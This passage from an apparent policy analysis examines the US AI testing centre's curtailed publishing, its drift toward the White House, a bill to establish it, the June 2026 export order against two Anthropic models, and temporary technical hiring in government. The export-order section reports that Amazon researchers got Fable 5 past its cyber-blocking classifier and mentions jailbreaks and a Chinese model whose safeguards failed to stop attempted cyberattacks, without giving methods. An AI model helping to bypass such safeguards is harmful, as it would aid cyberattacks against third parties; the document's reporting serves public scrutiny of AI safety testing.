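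Transformer noted that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute but none found by the US centre. The centre may have reported flaws that companies chose not to publish, but it probably found fewer because it has about a sixth of the UK institute's funding. Later in June, when the Commerce Department itself imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, the centre's tests again seem to have had little influence.

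### The instruction to stop publishing

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies put the order into effect. The Journal's report, summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relied on unnamed sources. The centre could still test models and share its findings inside government. Some officials also complained that the order had given the centre's work to a new group. A White House spokeswoman responded that carrying out Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort".

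The report linked the instruction to growing concern that people could use models like Mythos to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. That concern is a serious reason to hold back some results, and the UK institute also keeps some of its findings private.

It is harder to see why the same reason should apply to the centre's public assessments of Chinese models. The administration's own Action Plan called for the centre to study Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points and to publish the results "as appropriate". The 2027 budget request included $5 million for researching and publishing evaluations of frontier models.

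Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, made a similar point in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). He agreed with the administration's efforts to protect critical infrastructure and praised the NSA's expertise. But he argued that the centre's research on security flaws in the Chinese company DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products, and he asked officials to allow publication "to the extent possible". He addressed his letter to Cairncross and Kratsios at the White House, although the centre belongs to the Commerce Department.

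The halt was not complete. In July NIST published a joint assessment, with the UK institute, of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The assessment found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Other work remained unpublished, including the centre's findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, according to reports that Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, cited in a letter to Lutnick.

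Publishing mattered more to the centre than it would to a regulator, because no official has to respond to its findings. A public report was its main way of getting members of Congress, journalists and companies to ask what the government would do about them. If the centre can report only within the government, the officials who receive its findings can decide whether anyone else hears of them.

### Closer to the White House

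Fall resigned in July, three months after taking over. A Commerce official claimed that the appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns*. If so, the department hadn't made that clear in April, when its spokesman announced Fall as "the next Director" and praised his scientific leadership. Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean who had become NIST director only three weeks earlier, also became the centre's acting director. The department expected to name a permanent replacement within weeks.

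Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August. In the letter (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026), he asked for the specific reasons for the departures of Burns and Fall, the removal of the company agreements from the website and the block on publishing. He also asked how the department would measure the dangers of Chinese models while the centre had no permanent director. He set a deadline of 1 September, but a member of the minority party can't compel a department to reply.

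By October, administration officials had decided to bring the centre closer to the president. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said problems co-ordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be nearer to where the White House made its AI decisions. On 8 November the Associated Press, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), cited two anonymous former government officials as saying that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre still had no permanent head.

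Some people told the Associated Press that the move could give the centre more prominence, and perhaps more money, because it would work closer to Trump. The UK institute's direct line to Downing Street supports their view. The co-ordination problem was probably real too, since an evaluation that has to pass from the centre to NIST, then to the commerce secretary and then to several White House offices could easily arrive after the decision.

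Critics fear that White House officials could alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research group, told the Associated Press she hoped "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" could make policy that served the public. The reports contain no example of an altered finding. But an informal arrangement is hard for Congress to oversee, because on paper the centre still answers to the director of NIST.

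The UK comparison is also less reassuring because the two bodies differ in how much they can publish. The UK institute still publishes much of its research, and anyone can compare its directors' November letter with what the prime minister said about it. The American centre gained its new closeness after it had largely lost the right to publish, so if a president ignored or softened its advice, outsiders would be unlikely to notice. That is a good reason to let the centre publish again, at least in redacted form, whichever office its staff report to.

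### H.R. 9363

H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year for it, although Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The bill also calls for a study of whether to move the centre from NIST to another part of the Commerce Department or make it a separate agency within the department. Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, sponsored the bill, and the House science committee approved it unanimously in June.

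Obernolte proposed raising the sum to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. FedScoop reports that he said nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. Transformer points to a House rule that stopped the committee from exceeding a $20 million ceiling set by the members who control spending. Both explanations may be true, and neither reflects opposition to the centre. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the larger amount. Kratsios told Obernolte at the July hearing that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources". He wanted it to be able to recruit talented people for "tours of duty".

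Legal status would make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish the centre, and might reassure the researchers it wants to hire. But the bill's main provisions would leave the centre doing roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more", as Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer. Developers could still refuse to give it access to their models.

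Some lawmakers have discussed moving the centre to the Department of Energy, the Pentagon or the State Department, because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting economic growth could conflict with a finding that a profitable product is unsafe. A broader draft bill by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would have the centre license private auditors. Companies developing frontier models would have to employ one but could ignore its recommendations. Most Democrats objected to how far the draft would override state AI laws, and their opposition nearly ended its chances in this Congress. H.R. 9363 is narrower, but it too will lapse unless it becomes law before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

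## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

Ten days after Trump ruled out mandatory licences for new AI models, his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, required licences for two of Anthropic's. Anthropic took both offline for every customer, and Lutnick withdrew the order 18 days later. The US centre that tests AI models is part of his department, so he had testers of his own when he made the decision. Many people involved have described what happened, but most spoke anonymously, and both the company and the administration had reasons to present themselves as careful.

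### The launch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5, the public version, uses smaller AI systems, called classifiers, to block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to some members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which trusted organisations use Anthropic's models to defend their software.

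Anthropic alone decided to launch the models, but others knew a good deal about them. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had spent weeks testing Fable's safeguards with the US government, the UK institute and private testers. It said none of them had found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden help. It also said that narrower jailbreaks were probably unavoidable with any current model.

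The US centre seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline, Transformer reported, and its conclusions are not public. A person close to Anthropic said the government had approved the release, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), another source close to the company made the weaker claim that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and nobody had objected. No law required approval, so it may not have been any official's job to give or refuse it.

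### From Amazon to the treasury secretary

Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to give cybersecurity help that its safeguards should have blocked. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models and has invested at least $13 billion in the company. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) bases its account of what followed on two unnamed people familiar with Amazon. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, adding that the cyber abilities of every leading model worried him. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' sources.

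A technical finding had therefore gone from a company's laboratory to a cabinet member within a day. It did not pass through the centre first in any of these accounts, although the centre's staff were among the officials best able to judge it.

There are conflicting accounts of Friday 12 June. An administration official told Axios that the government had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" but provided no details. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

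Lutnick signed the letter, but he had phoned Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at Trump's direction, according to an unnamed US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Transformer relays Politico's list of the officials who weighed in: Bessent; Lutnick; the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross; Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department; and three White House staff members, Will Scharf, Richard Walters and Walker Barrett. Chris Fall, then the centre's director, is not on the list, though he had reportedly been briefed on the model's abilities.

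Anthropic argued that the finding was minor and later reported that every model it tried, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the most worrying result in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, a security executive whom Anthropic had shown the report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

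In support of the government's position, an administration official told Axios that other models did not reach Mythos's level, so a gap in Fable's safeguards might matter more than the same gap in a weaker model. The main question is whether a small gap is a sign of larger ones. A testing team could investigate that, but hardly in the time between Jassy's call on Thursday and the ultimatum at 1 p.m. on Friday.

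### Why an order about foreigners affected everyone

Companies normally work out from published rules whether they need a licence to export something. Lutnick instead used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, privately tell one company that it now needs a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the two legal grounds he cited. One is a rule about items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The other is a provision of a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

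American rules also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, or a "deemed export". Lutnick applied this rule to the use of a model. Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign national could use Fable or Mythos, whether a customer in Paris, a student in Chicago or one of its own engineers. Lawful permanent residents did not count as foreign.

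The order took effect immediately, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for Americans as well. According to the US official who spoke to Axios, Amodei called Lutnick back that night after realising that the letter meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

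The order's legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the same bureau treated remote use of cloud software as outside its export rules. A bill in Congress would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the bureau lacked that power. On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

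Using an existing tool made the order quick. Kessler told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). By contrast, the State, Defense and Energy departments normally review export licence applications. The Commerce Department avoided the clearance delays of the invented example, but it also skipped the stage at which scientists in other departments might have questioned the draft.

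### Two weeks of talks

By Sunday 14 June, senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington. They met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday, with Cairncross present, and Fall held technical meetings with the company and the administration. Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. They cite press accounts that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass. Many AI security experts consider such safeguards impossible with current models, so if that was the condition, no test result could have met it.

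A narrower condition emerged over the next two weeks. Anthropic trained a new classifier to block what Amazon had reported and wanted to show that it had already solved the problem. The centre and the NSA told the company that the changes were not good enough, and it made further changes. This part of the story matters most for judging the centre's influence, and it comes from the same unnamed US official.

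Anthropic says that the final classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, although it also blocks more harmless coding requests. According to the company, the centre's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". That view can be consistent with rejecting the first fix, since safeguards can be strong overall and still miss one technique. But this is Anthropic's summary of the centre's view, and the centre had no public report of its own.

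On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos 5 again. He had determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place", according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Fable 5 stayed offline. The Pentagon and the NSA had not yet approved its return, although other agencies were satisfied, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 27 June, citing unnamed sources. Lutnick withdrew the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back online the next day. He announced on X that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", the Miami Herald reported.

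The government could still issue a similar order after the withdrawal. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not use the voluntary testing route in Trump's June order. Developers therefore had a stronger reason to submit models for testing than before the dispute.

### Did the centre's advice count?

One reading is that officials ignored their own testers when they imposed the order and relied on them when they lifted it. Imposing it required an open-ended judgment about whether the model was too dangerous to leave on the market, while lifting it depended on whether a new safeguard blocked a known technique, which a test can answer. The second decision fits Weiss's conditions for instrumental use.

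The best evidence for this reading is that officials rejected the first fix. Every further day the models were offline lost Anthropic business. It also embarrassed an administration that was promoting American AI to its allies through an export programme, as Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) pointed out. If officials had wanted only a technical excuse to end the dispute, they could have accepted the first version.

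It is less certain that anyone ignored the centre. Its pre-launch tests could not have covered Amazon's finding, which came later, so an official could have believed everything the centre had reported and still worried. Kessler testified that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks". When a congresswoman pressed him on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the centre's job. In S&P Global's account of the exchange, he did not say that the centre had recommended the order or that its staff had seen Amazon's report before Lutnick sent the letter. The US official who spoke to Axios said the government ran its own tests once the issue clearly needed attention, which could mean before or after the order.

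The rival reading is that political bargaining settled the outcome and officials used the test to justify it. The NSA had been pushing for controls before Amazon called, and even before Fable's launch, according to a Washington Post report relayed by Herrera and Nolan. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations that would get access to Mythos, and Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed person who said that suspected access to Mythos by a China-linked group was part of the reason for the order. Axios' *Scoop* (12 June 2026) reports another explanation from an official, who said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its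 own defences, perhaps within a few weeks.

Officials therefore gave several reasons for the order, and a better classifier was a direct answer to only one of them.

| Reason for the order | Who gave it | What would resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign military intelligence services might use the models | Lutnick, in his letter | Control over who gets access |
| Another company had bypassed the safeguards | An unnamed official, in Axios | A better safeguard |
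| The government's defences were not ready | An unnamed official, in Axios | Time |
| A China-linked group might already have used Mythos | One unnamed person, in Albergotti | Control over who gets access |

The sequence in which the models returned also counts against the idea that the classifier test alone decided the matter. Mythos 5 came back first, although it has fewer safeguards, so who its users were must have mattered more than the new classifier. That same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, without any export order. The similar treatment of two rival companies looks more like a general policy of staged releases than a response to one company's test results.

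Political officials were also working towards a settlement. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access, according to Transformer. The department had a legal case it might lose, and Anthropic was preparing to go public. Anthropic promised designated government partners earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to work beside government testers, and computing power for government research. Some of this extended existing work, and none of it was needed to fix the classifier.

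Hostility to Anthropic probably made the order easier to impose. The company was still quarreling with the Pentagon, and Lawfare published a comment that Anthropic's name was "already mud in the White House". But the hostility can't explain why the same administration reversed the decision in less than three weeks.

The most likely account combines the two readings: Bessent, Wiles and others wanted a deal, and the testers could hold it up until Anthropic met one technical condition. On this account, the centre influenced how good the fix had to be, but had little say in whether the government should have shut the models down or what else Anthropic had to promise. I have only moderate confidence in this account because it relies heavily on one unnamed official who had reason to make the process sound rigorous.

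### Evidence that would settle it

Dated documents would best show which of the two readings is right. If the centre sent Lutnick written advice before 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, it would show whether he overruled his testers, followed them or never asked. For the withdrawal, the most useful document would be the standard for the new classifier. A pass mark that officials set before the test, and a record of the first version failing it, would support the view that the test influenced the decision. If officials and Anthropic had already agreed the terms and a date for Fable's return before the centre reported, the test was probably cover for a decision already made. It would also help to know whether the government tried Amazon's technique on other companies' models, since Anthropic claimed that weaker ones could produce the same results.

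In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June which technical evaluations lay behind the order, who had taken part in them, whether other models had the same capability and what criteria he would use to lift the restrictions. They requested answers by 26 June, the day Lutnick let Mythos 5 return to approved users. In his testimony three weeks later, Kessler identified no specific evaluation, according to S&P Global. The centre could not easily supply this information itself while the reported pause on its public reports lasted.

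## Fellowships, secondments and short-term hiring in Washington

Most federal agencies and congressional offices have no equivalent of the US centre's testing staff. When they need someone who understands AI models, they often bring people in for a year or two. An outside organisation may select these people, pay them or hold their old jobs open. Since 2023 such arrangements have brought several hundred technical people into government. Keeping them there has been much harder, and there is little evidence about how often they changed a decision.

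### Selection, pay and authority

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington non-profit, runs the best-known AI policy fellowship. By its own count, it has placed more than 80 fellows since 2022, mostly in AI and biotechnology policy, and was training and placing another 35 in 2026. Fellows work in Congress, federal agencies, the White House and think tanks.

Horizon chooses its fellows through written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test, according to Binghamton University's student notice *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). A co-founder told The Chronicle of Philanthropy in 2023 that fellows then get about ten weeks of part-time training in how policy is made and how to write for policymakers. Fellows approach the offices that interest them, and each office decides whom it wants. Horizon pays the salary and benefits,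 but the host directs and supervises the work.

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a scientific society, has placed scientists in Congress as fellows since 1973, and later began placing them in federal agencies too. TechCongress, a non-profit, has placed technologists in congressional offices since 2016.

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 provides the main legal route for secondments. It lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, state and local governments and certain non-profits, but not from companies. An assignment can last up to two years, and the agency can extend it by up to two more. The agency and the home employer agree how to split the salary.

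The table sets these arrangements beside two recent federal hiring drives, the AI talent surge and the US Tech Force.

| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Length | Usual authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon fellowship | Horizon, then the host | Horizon | Up to two years | Drafts and advises |
| AAAS fellowship | AAAS or a partner society, then the host | AAAS, a partner society or the host agency | One year, sometimes renewed | Drafts and advises |
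| TechCongress fellowship | TechCongress, then the host | TechCongress | About a year | Drafts and advises |
| Intergovernmental assignment | The agency, with the home employer's consent | Either employer or both | Up to two years, plus an extension | Can run a programme |
| Talent surge, temporary post | The agency | The agency | Up to four years | Depends on the post |
| Tech Force, early-career engineer | The central personnel office screens, the agency hires | The agency | Two years | Technology projects |
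| Tech Force, manager on company leave | The company nominates, the government hires | The agency, while company shares keep vesting | One to two years | Technology projects |

Temporary staff vary in authority more than their job titles suggest. A fellow in a senator's office can draft a bill or write the questions for a hearing, but only the senator can introduce the bill. An academic on an intergovernmental assignment can have much more power. The National Science Foundation, which funds university research, has long used such academics to run its grant programmes, where they may make the funding decisions themselves.

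### What evaluations measure

Founders Pledge, which advises donors, assessed the Horizon programme by interviewing fellows and people who knew the programme well. *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that every fellow who had finished by then had stayed in policy or public service. The evaluators still thought it too early to judge the programme's effect on careers. Their caution was justified, because people who apply for a policy fellowship usually want a policy career already, and some would have found one anyway.

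*Getting your foot in the door* (2025), from the People Lab at Harvard, deals with this problem by comparing the fellows of a public service programme with finalists who narrowly missed a place. The researchers tracked whether members of each group later had a government job, had any job or enrolled in graduate study. This design is much stronger, but it still measures only careers. It would not show whether a fellow who stayed in government for 20 years had altered any decision, or that another had corrected a bill's definition of a frontier model a month before leaving.

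How long fellows stay is still worth measuring. If Cohen and Levinthal are right that newcomers need years to learn an organisation's routines, a fellow who stays will be far more useful in the fifth year than in the first. But funders also want to know whether fellows change what their offices do, and retention figures don't show that.

Horizon may already have the data to test whether its fellows change what congressional offices do. Most fellows receive several offers, so some offices want a fellow and don't get one. Researchers could compare those offices with the ones that got a fellow, looking at bills, hearing questions and amendments before and after the fellowship year. The trial with 96 congressional offices used a similar measure, counting bills that mentioned research. Fellows probably choose the offices where they expect to achieve most, which would bias the comparison, and with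 a few dozen fellows a year, researchers could detect only a large effect.

### Who pays the fellows

In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is a grant-maker financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and has been one of the largest funders of AI safety research. The article argued that the network was pushing policymakers to focus on AI catastrophe, which might crowd out other concerns and benefit leading AI companies with ties to the network. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the article for Fortune, described the influence as covert.

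Open Philanthropy gave Horizon its first $2.9 million. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave $11.8 million of that, or 39%. Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manage accounts for other donors, so the filings don't show who originally gave the money.

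Horizon defends itself by pointing to how the programme works. Fellows decide which offices to approach, the offices decide whom to take, and the host office directs the work. According to a profile by fundsforNGOs, Horizon also says it accepts no government or corporate money and works with organisations across the political spectrum. Its co-founder said the programme came about because he kept meeting people who wanted to move into policy and had very few programmes to send them to.

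These answers work well against the charge that a funder tells fellows what to do, but less well against the charge that it chooses who gets in. A foundation that worries about AI catastrophe doesn't have to instruct anyone if it pays for a programme that attracts people with the same worry. An office looking for free technical help might then choose among several excellent candidates who broadly agree with one another. Offices could correct for this by also taking people from programmes with different funders, but only if they know who funds each one. They could disclose each fellow's funding in their staff lists at almost no cost.

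"Took over Washington" was an exaggeration for a dozen or so people in a city where Congress alone employs thousands of staff. A few people can still have a lot of influence when a subject is new and few offices are working on it, as with AI in 2023. But their effect on any particular decision, such as export controls on advanced AI chips, is hard to isolate.

The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* discusses Horizon's placements alongside the debate over export controls, which limit what American companies can sell to China. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI risk and tend to favour the controls. National security hawks also favour them, because they want to slow China's military use of AI. A senator with a Horizon fellow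 on the staff might therefore back the controls for reasons unrelated to the fellow. The controls also fit only partly with the idea that the network serves industry, since they may protect American AI developers from Chinese rivals but reduce American chipmakers' sales.

The best evidence would be a draft that changed after a fellow arrived, but neither the critics nor Horizon's supporters have produced such a draft for export controls.

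### The AI talent surge

Direct hiring of specialists avoids the question of outside funding. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that began a "National AI Talent Surge" across the federal government. Officials wanted to use AI in public services, build the capacity to regulate it and strengthen research. Only the second aim is directly about technical advice on policy.

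Applications for AI posts in the government's technology fellowships rose by an average of 288% in the month after the order, according to the AI and Tech Talent Task Force's progress report to the president, *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024). By the end of March 2024, the government had hired more than 172 people outside the Defense Department. Agencies planned over 500 more hires by September 2025 and still reported needing at least 350 beyond that.

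Two exceptions to normal hiring rules helped agencies hire AI staff. Agencies used direct hire authority, which lets them skip the usual rating and ranking of candidates, for about 30% of their AI job announcements. They could also make temporary appointments of up to four years and adjust the qualifications. The UK institute obtained its exceptions from open competition for much the same reason.

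The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, reported that agencies had brought in over 250 "AI practitioners" by November 2024 (OPM, 2024). Probably fewer than that could evaluate a frontier model, because the hiring surge also recruited programme managers, lawyers, economists and recruiters for "AI-enabling" roles, and many of the engineers worked on projects such as shortening Social Security waiting times.

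The task force's letter to Biden gives one example of influence on policy, crediting the new employees with having "written policy for the safe and trustworthy use of AI in government". This probably refers to a March 2024 memo from the White House budget office, which told agencies to appoint chief AI officers and manage the risks of their own AI systems. The experts were government employees, and the budget director made the decision. The president's order had already called for the memo, so their advice fed into a planned decision, and agencies had to comply with the result.

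The example has weaknesses, since the task force was reporting on its own success and named no individuals, and the budget office would have had to write a memo even without the new staff. Still, the specialists were apparently there for the drafting, when the options were still open. Russell Vought, Trump's budget director, replaced the memo in April 2025 with one about speeding up the use of AI, but he kept the role of chief AI officer, which lasted longer than most of the surge's recruits stayed in government.

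Angelica Quirarte, who helped hire about 250 AI specialists, estimated in April 2025 that about 10% of them were still in the federal government. Bennett (2025), in *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden*, reported that many lost their jobs when Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency dismissed probationary and fixed-term staff. Others went when Musk's team absorbed the US Digital Service and closed 18F, two offices that had built technology for other agencies. Quirarte had planned to stay under Trump but resigned after 23 days.

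Her estimate is the only one available, and it may be too low. The US Digital Corps, one of the fellowships that recruited for the surge, graduated its largest class yet in July 2026 (Robles, 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*). The fellowship lasts two years, so these fellows must have started in 2024 and kept their places through the cuts. It may have helped that the fellowship is designed to lead young technologists into permanent jobs.

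Agencies could easily dismiss the new specialists because federal employees are usually on probation for their first year or two. About a quarter of the federal job listings since 2016 that specified AI skills appeared from 2024 onward, according to Brookings, a think tank. A cut to probationary staff was therefore bound to fall heavily on AI specialists, even if nobody was targeting them.

Academics on loan to the government were also vulnerable to job cuts. In February 2025 the National Science Foundation cut 168 people, about 10% of its staff. Half were specialists on contract, many of whom had full-time jobs at universities and other institutions, according to Axios' *Cuts drain federal government of technical expertise*. The same month, the administration planned to dismiss 497 probationary employees at NIST, the US centre's parent agency.

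Frazier (2025), in *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain*, argues that cutting NIST staff would make the administration's own AI projects harder to complete. Supporters of the cuts might argue that removing cautious officials would let AI develop faster, but Frazier answers that NIST staff mostly carry out policies that others set, so removing them wouldn't change the policy.

The surge makes it harder to treat lack of capacity and politics as competing explanations. In early 2025 the government lacked specialists largely because its leaders had dismissed them. If an official misunderstood a model evaluation that summer, the mistake might look like evidence of weak absorptive capacity, but a political decision would have caused that weakness.

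### The US Tech Force

By December 2025, after almost 20,000 technology workers had left during its cuts, the administration was recruiting technologists again. The US Tech Force offers engineers and data specialists, most of them early in their careers, two-year posts in federal agencies. Scott Kupor, the director of OPM, said the first group of 1,000 might be ready as soon as the end of March.

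Hiring was slow to start and then accelerated.

| Date | Tech Force staff at work |
|---|---|
| May 2026 | 10, with 180 to 200 hired |
| June 2026 | About 60 |
| Mid-November 2026 | About 500 |

The November figure of 500 engineers comes from FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). It is half the original goal and twice the talent surge's first-year total, but only about 2.5% of the number of technology workers who had left. An OPM spokesperson said the programme would still reach 1,000.

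The delays had little to do with a shortage of applicants. On 2 June, Kupor (2026) told agencies in *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions* that 1,829 qualified technology candidates were available to hire immediately through the Tech Force and other schemes. At that point, the Tech Force had at most a few dozen people in post.

Kupor blamed the hiring process. OPM tests and screens candidates centrally and sends agencies a list, but agency personnel offices weren't used to hiring this way and were confused about which ordinary rules applied, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). The housing department's chief information officer added that those offices were busy with other priorities. Dawn Zimmer, his counterpart at the Department of Energy, complained about how long it took to get people started after an agency chose them. This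 resembles the American cities that dropped successful new letters, because OPM had done the difficult part but each agency still had to do something that wasn't yet part of anyone's routine.

Pay was less of a problem than usual for the Tech Force. Most recruits come in at GS-14, the second-highest of the 15 grades on the main federal pay scale, and earn between $150,000 and $200,000. Digital Corps fellows in Washington started at $86,000. A person familiar with the Tech Force told Nextgov/FCW that applicants lacked the skills and experience typical of a GS-14, and wondered how the recruits' colleagues would feel about the pay.

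The Digital Corps was meant to lead to permanent jobs, but by May it had not taken on a new class since Trump's return. Tech Force engineers are not necessarily expected to stay, and the programme's partner companies help to create "paths for Tech Force alumni into the private sector", as OPM put it. A department may therefore get two useful years from each engineer and then have to find a replacement.

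Tech Force recruits build software, improve data systems and help agencies adopt AI, and many work in self-contained teams. The programme was not set up to give advice on AI safety. Kupor planned to use some recruits to look for fraud in the health insurance programme for federal employees. The Tech Force's closest link to frontier AI risk is Trump's June order on frontier models, which told OPM to expand cybersecurity hiring through the programme within 60 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*. Engineers who find and fix flaws in government systems would help to defend against models like Mythos, but they wouldn't necessarily take part in decisions about what to ask of the company that built one.

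### Staff on leave from technology companies

The Tech Force also wants more than 100 experienced managers from technology companies, including OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir. They would take one or two years of unpaid leave while remaining employees of their companies. By May 2026 only three or four were in the process of joining.

Two federal laws make it difficult to hire technology company staff for short terms. One prohibits outside pay for government work, and the other bars officials from working on matters in which they have a financial interest. Technology companies pay staff partly in restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that "vest", or are delivered, in instalments while the person remains employed. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) asked the Justice Department whether a manager whose shares kept vesting during government service would be receiving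 illegal outside pay.

The Justice Department's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026) concluded that it was generally legal for a company's shares to keep vesting while an employee was on leave to work for Tech Force. The main reason was that the company had awarded the shares for earlier work and would also let them vest during other kinds of leave. The department's lawyers also considered whether the employee could influence the government on the company's behalf. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) had assured them that Tech Force staff would be "working on discrete technology projects and not in policymaking positions", and asked them to assume that each person would stay out of any matter affecting the company.

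The lawyers based their opinion on a large, publicly traded company with many kinds of customers and did not consider complications at start-ups. OpenAI and xAI were privately held when the opinion appeared in March, so its reasoning fits them less well than it fits Microsoft.

The conditions also limit how useful the managers could be as advisers. An engineer from OpenAI would know a great deal about frontier models, but almost any rule on them would affect OpenAI. Strict recusal would prevent the engineer from advising on the subject they know best, while a reading loose enough to allow that advice would remove the protection on which the legal opinion relies. *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has advertised a similar scheme for young recruits, "War Force", with access to "policymaking and national-scale impact". That promise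 would be hard to reconcile with OPM's assurance if the Pentagon recruited people on company leave.

Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, said in Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026) that an official who advised on AI while holding AI stock "would have been a no-go" in that administration. Cynthia Brown of Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group, asked why the government was replacing its own technologists with people who might still be beholden to another employer. In August CREW also filed a complaint about Kupor himself. *OPM IG Complaint re Scott Kupor financial conflict of interest* (2026) alleges that he held shares in Robinhood, a financial technology company, while it was a Tech Force partner. He had reported selling Robinhood stock in June.

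OPM's defence is that few experienced people will take a government salary if they must also give up shares they have largely earned. This is reasonable, since recruits already face a pay cut. However, Rogelberg (2026) reported in *The Trump administration is blurring the public and private sector workforce* that Kupor would not rule out conflicts of interest. OPM called the opinion "modest, but powerful", partly because other agencies can now design similar schemes.

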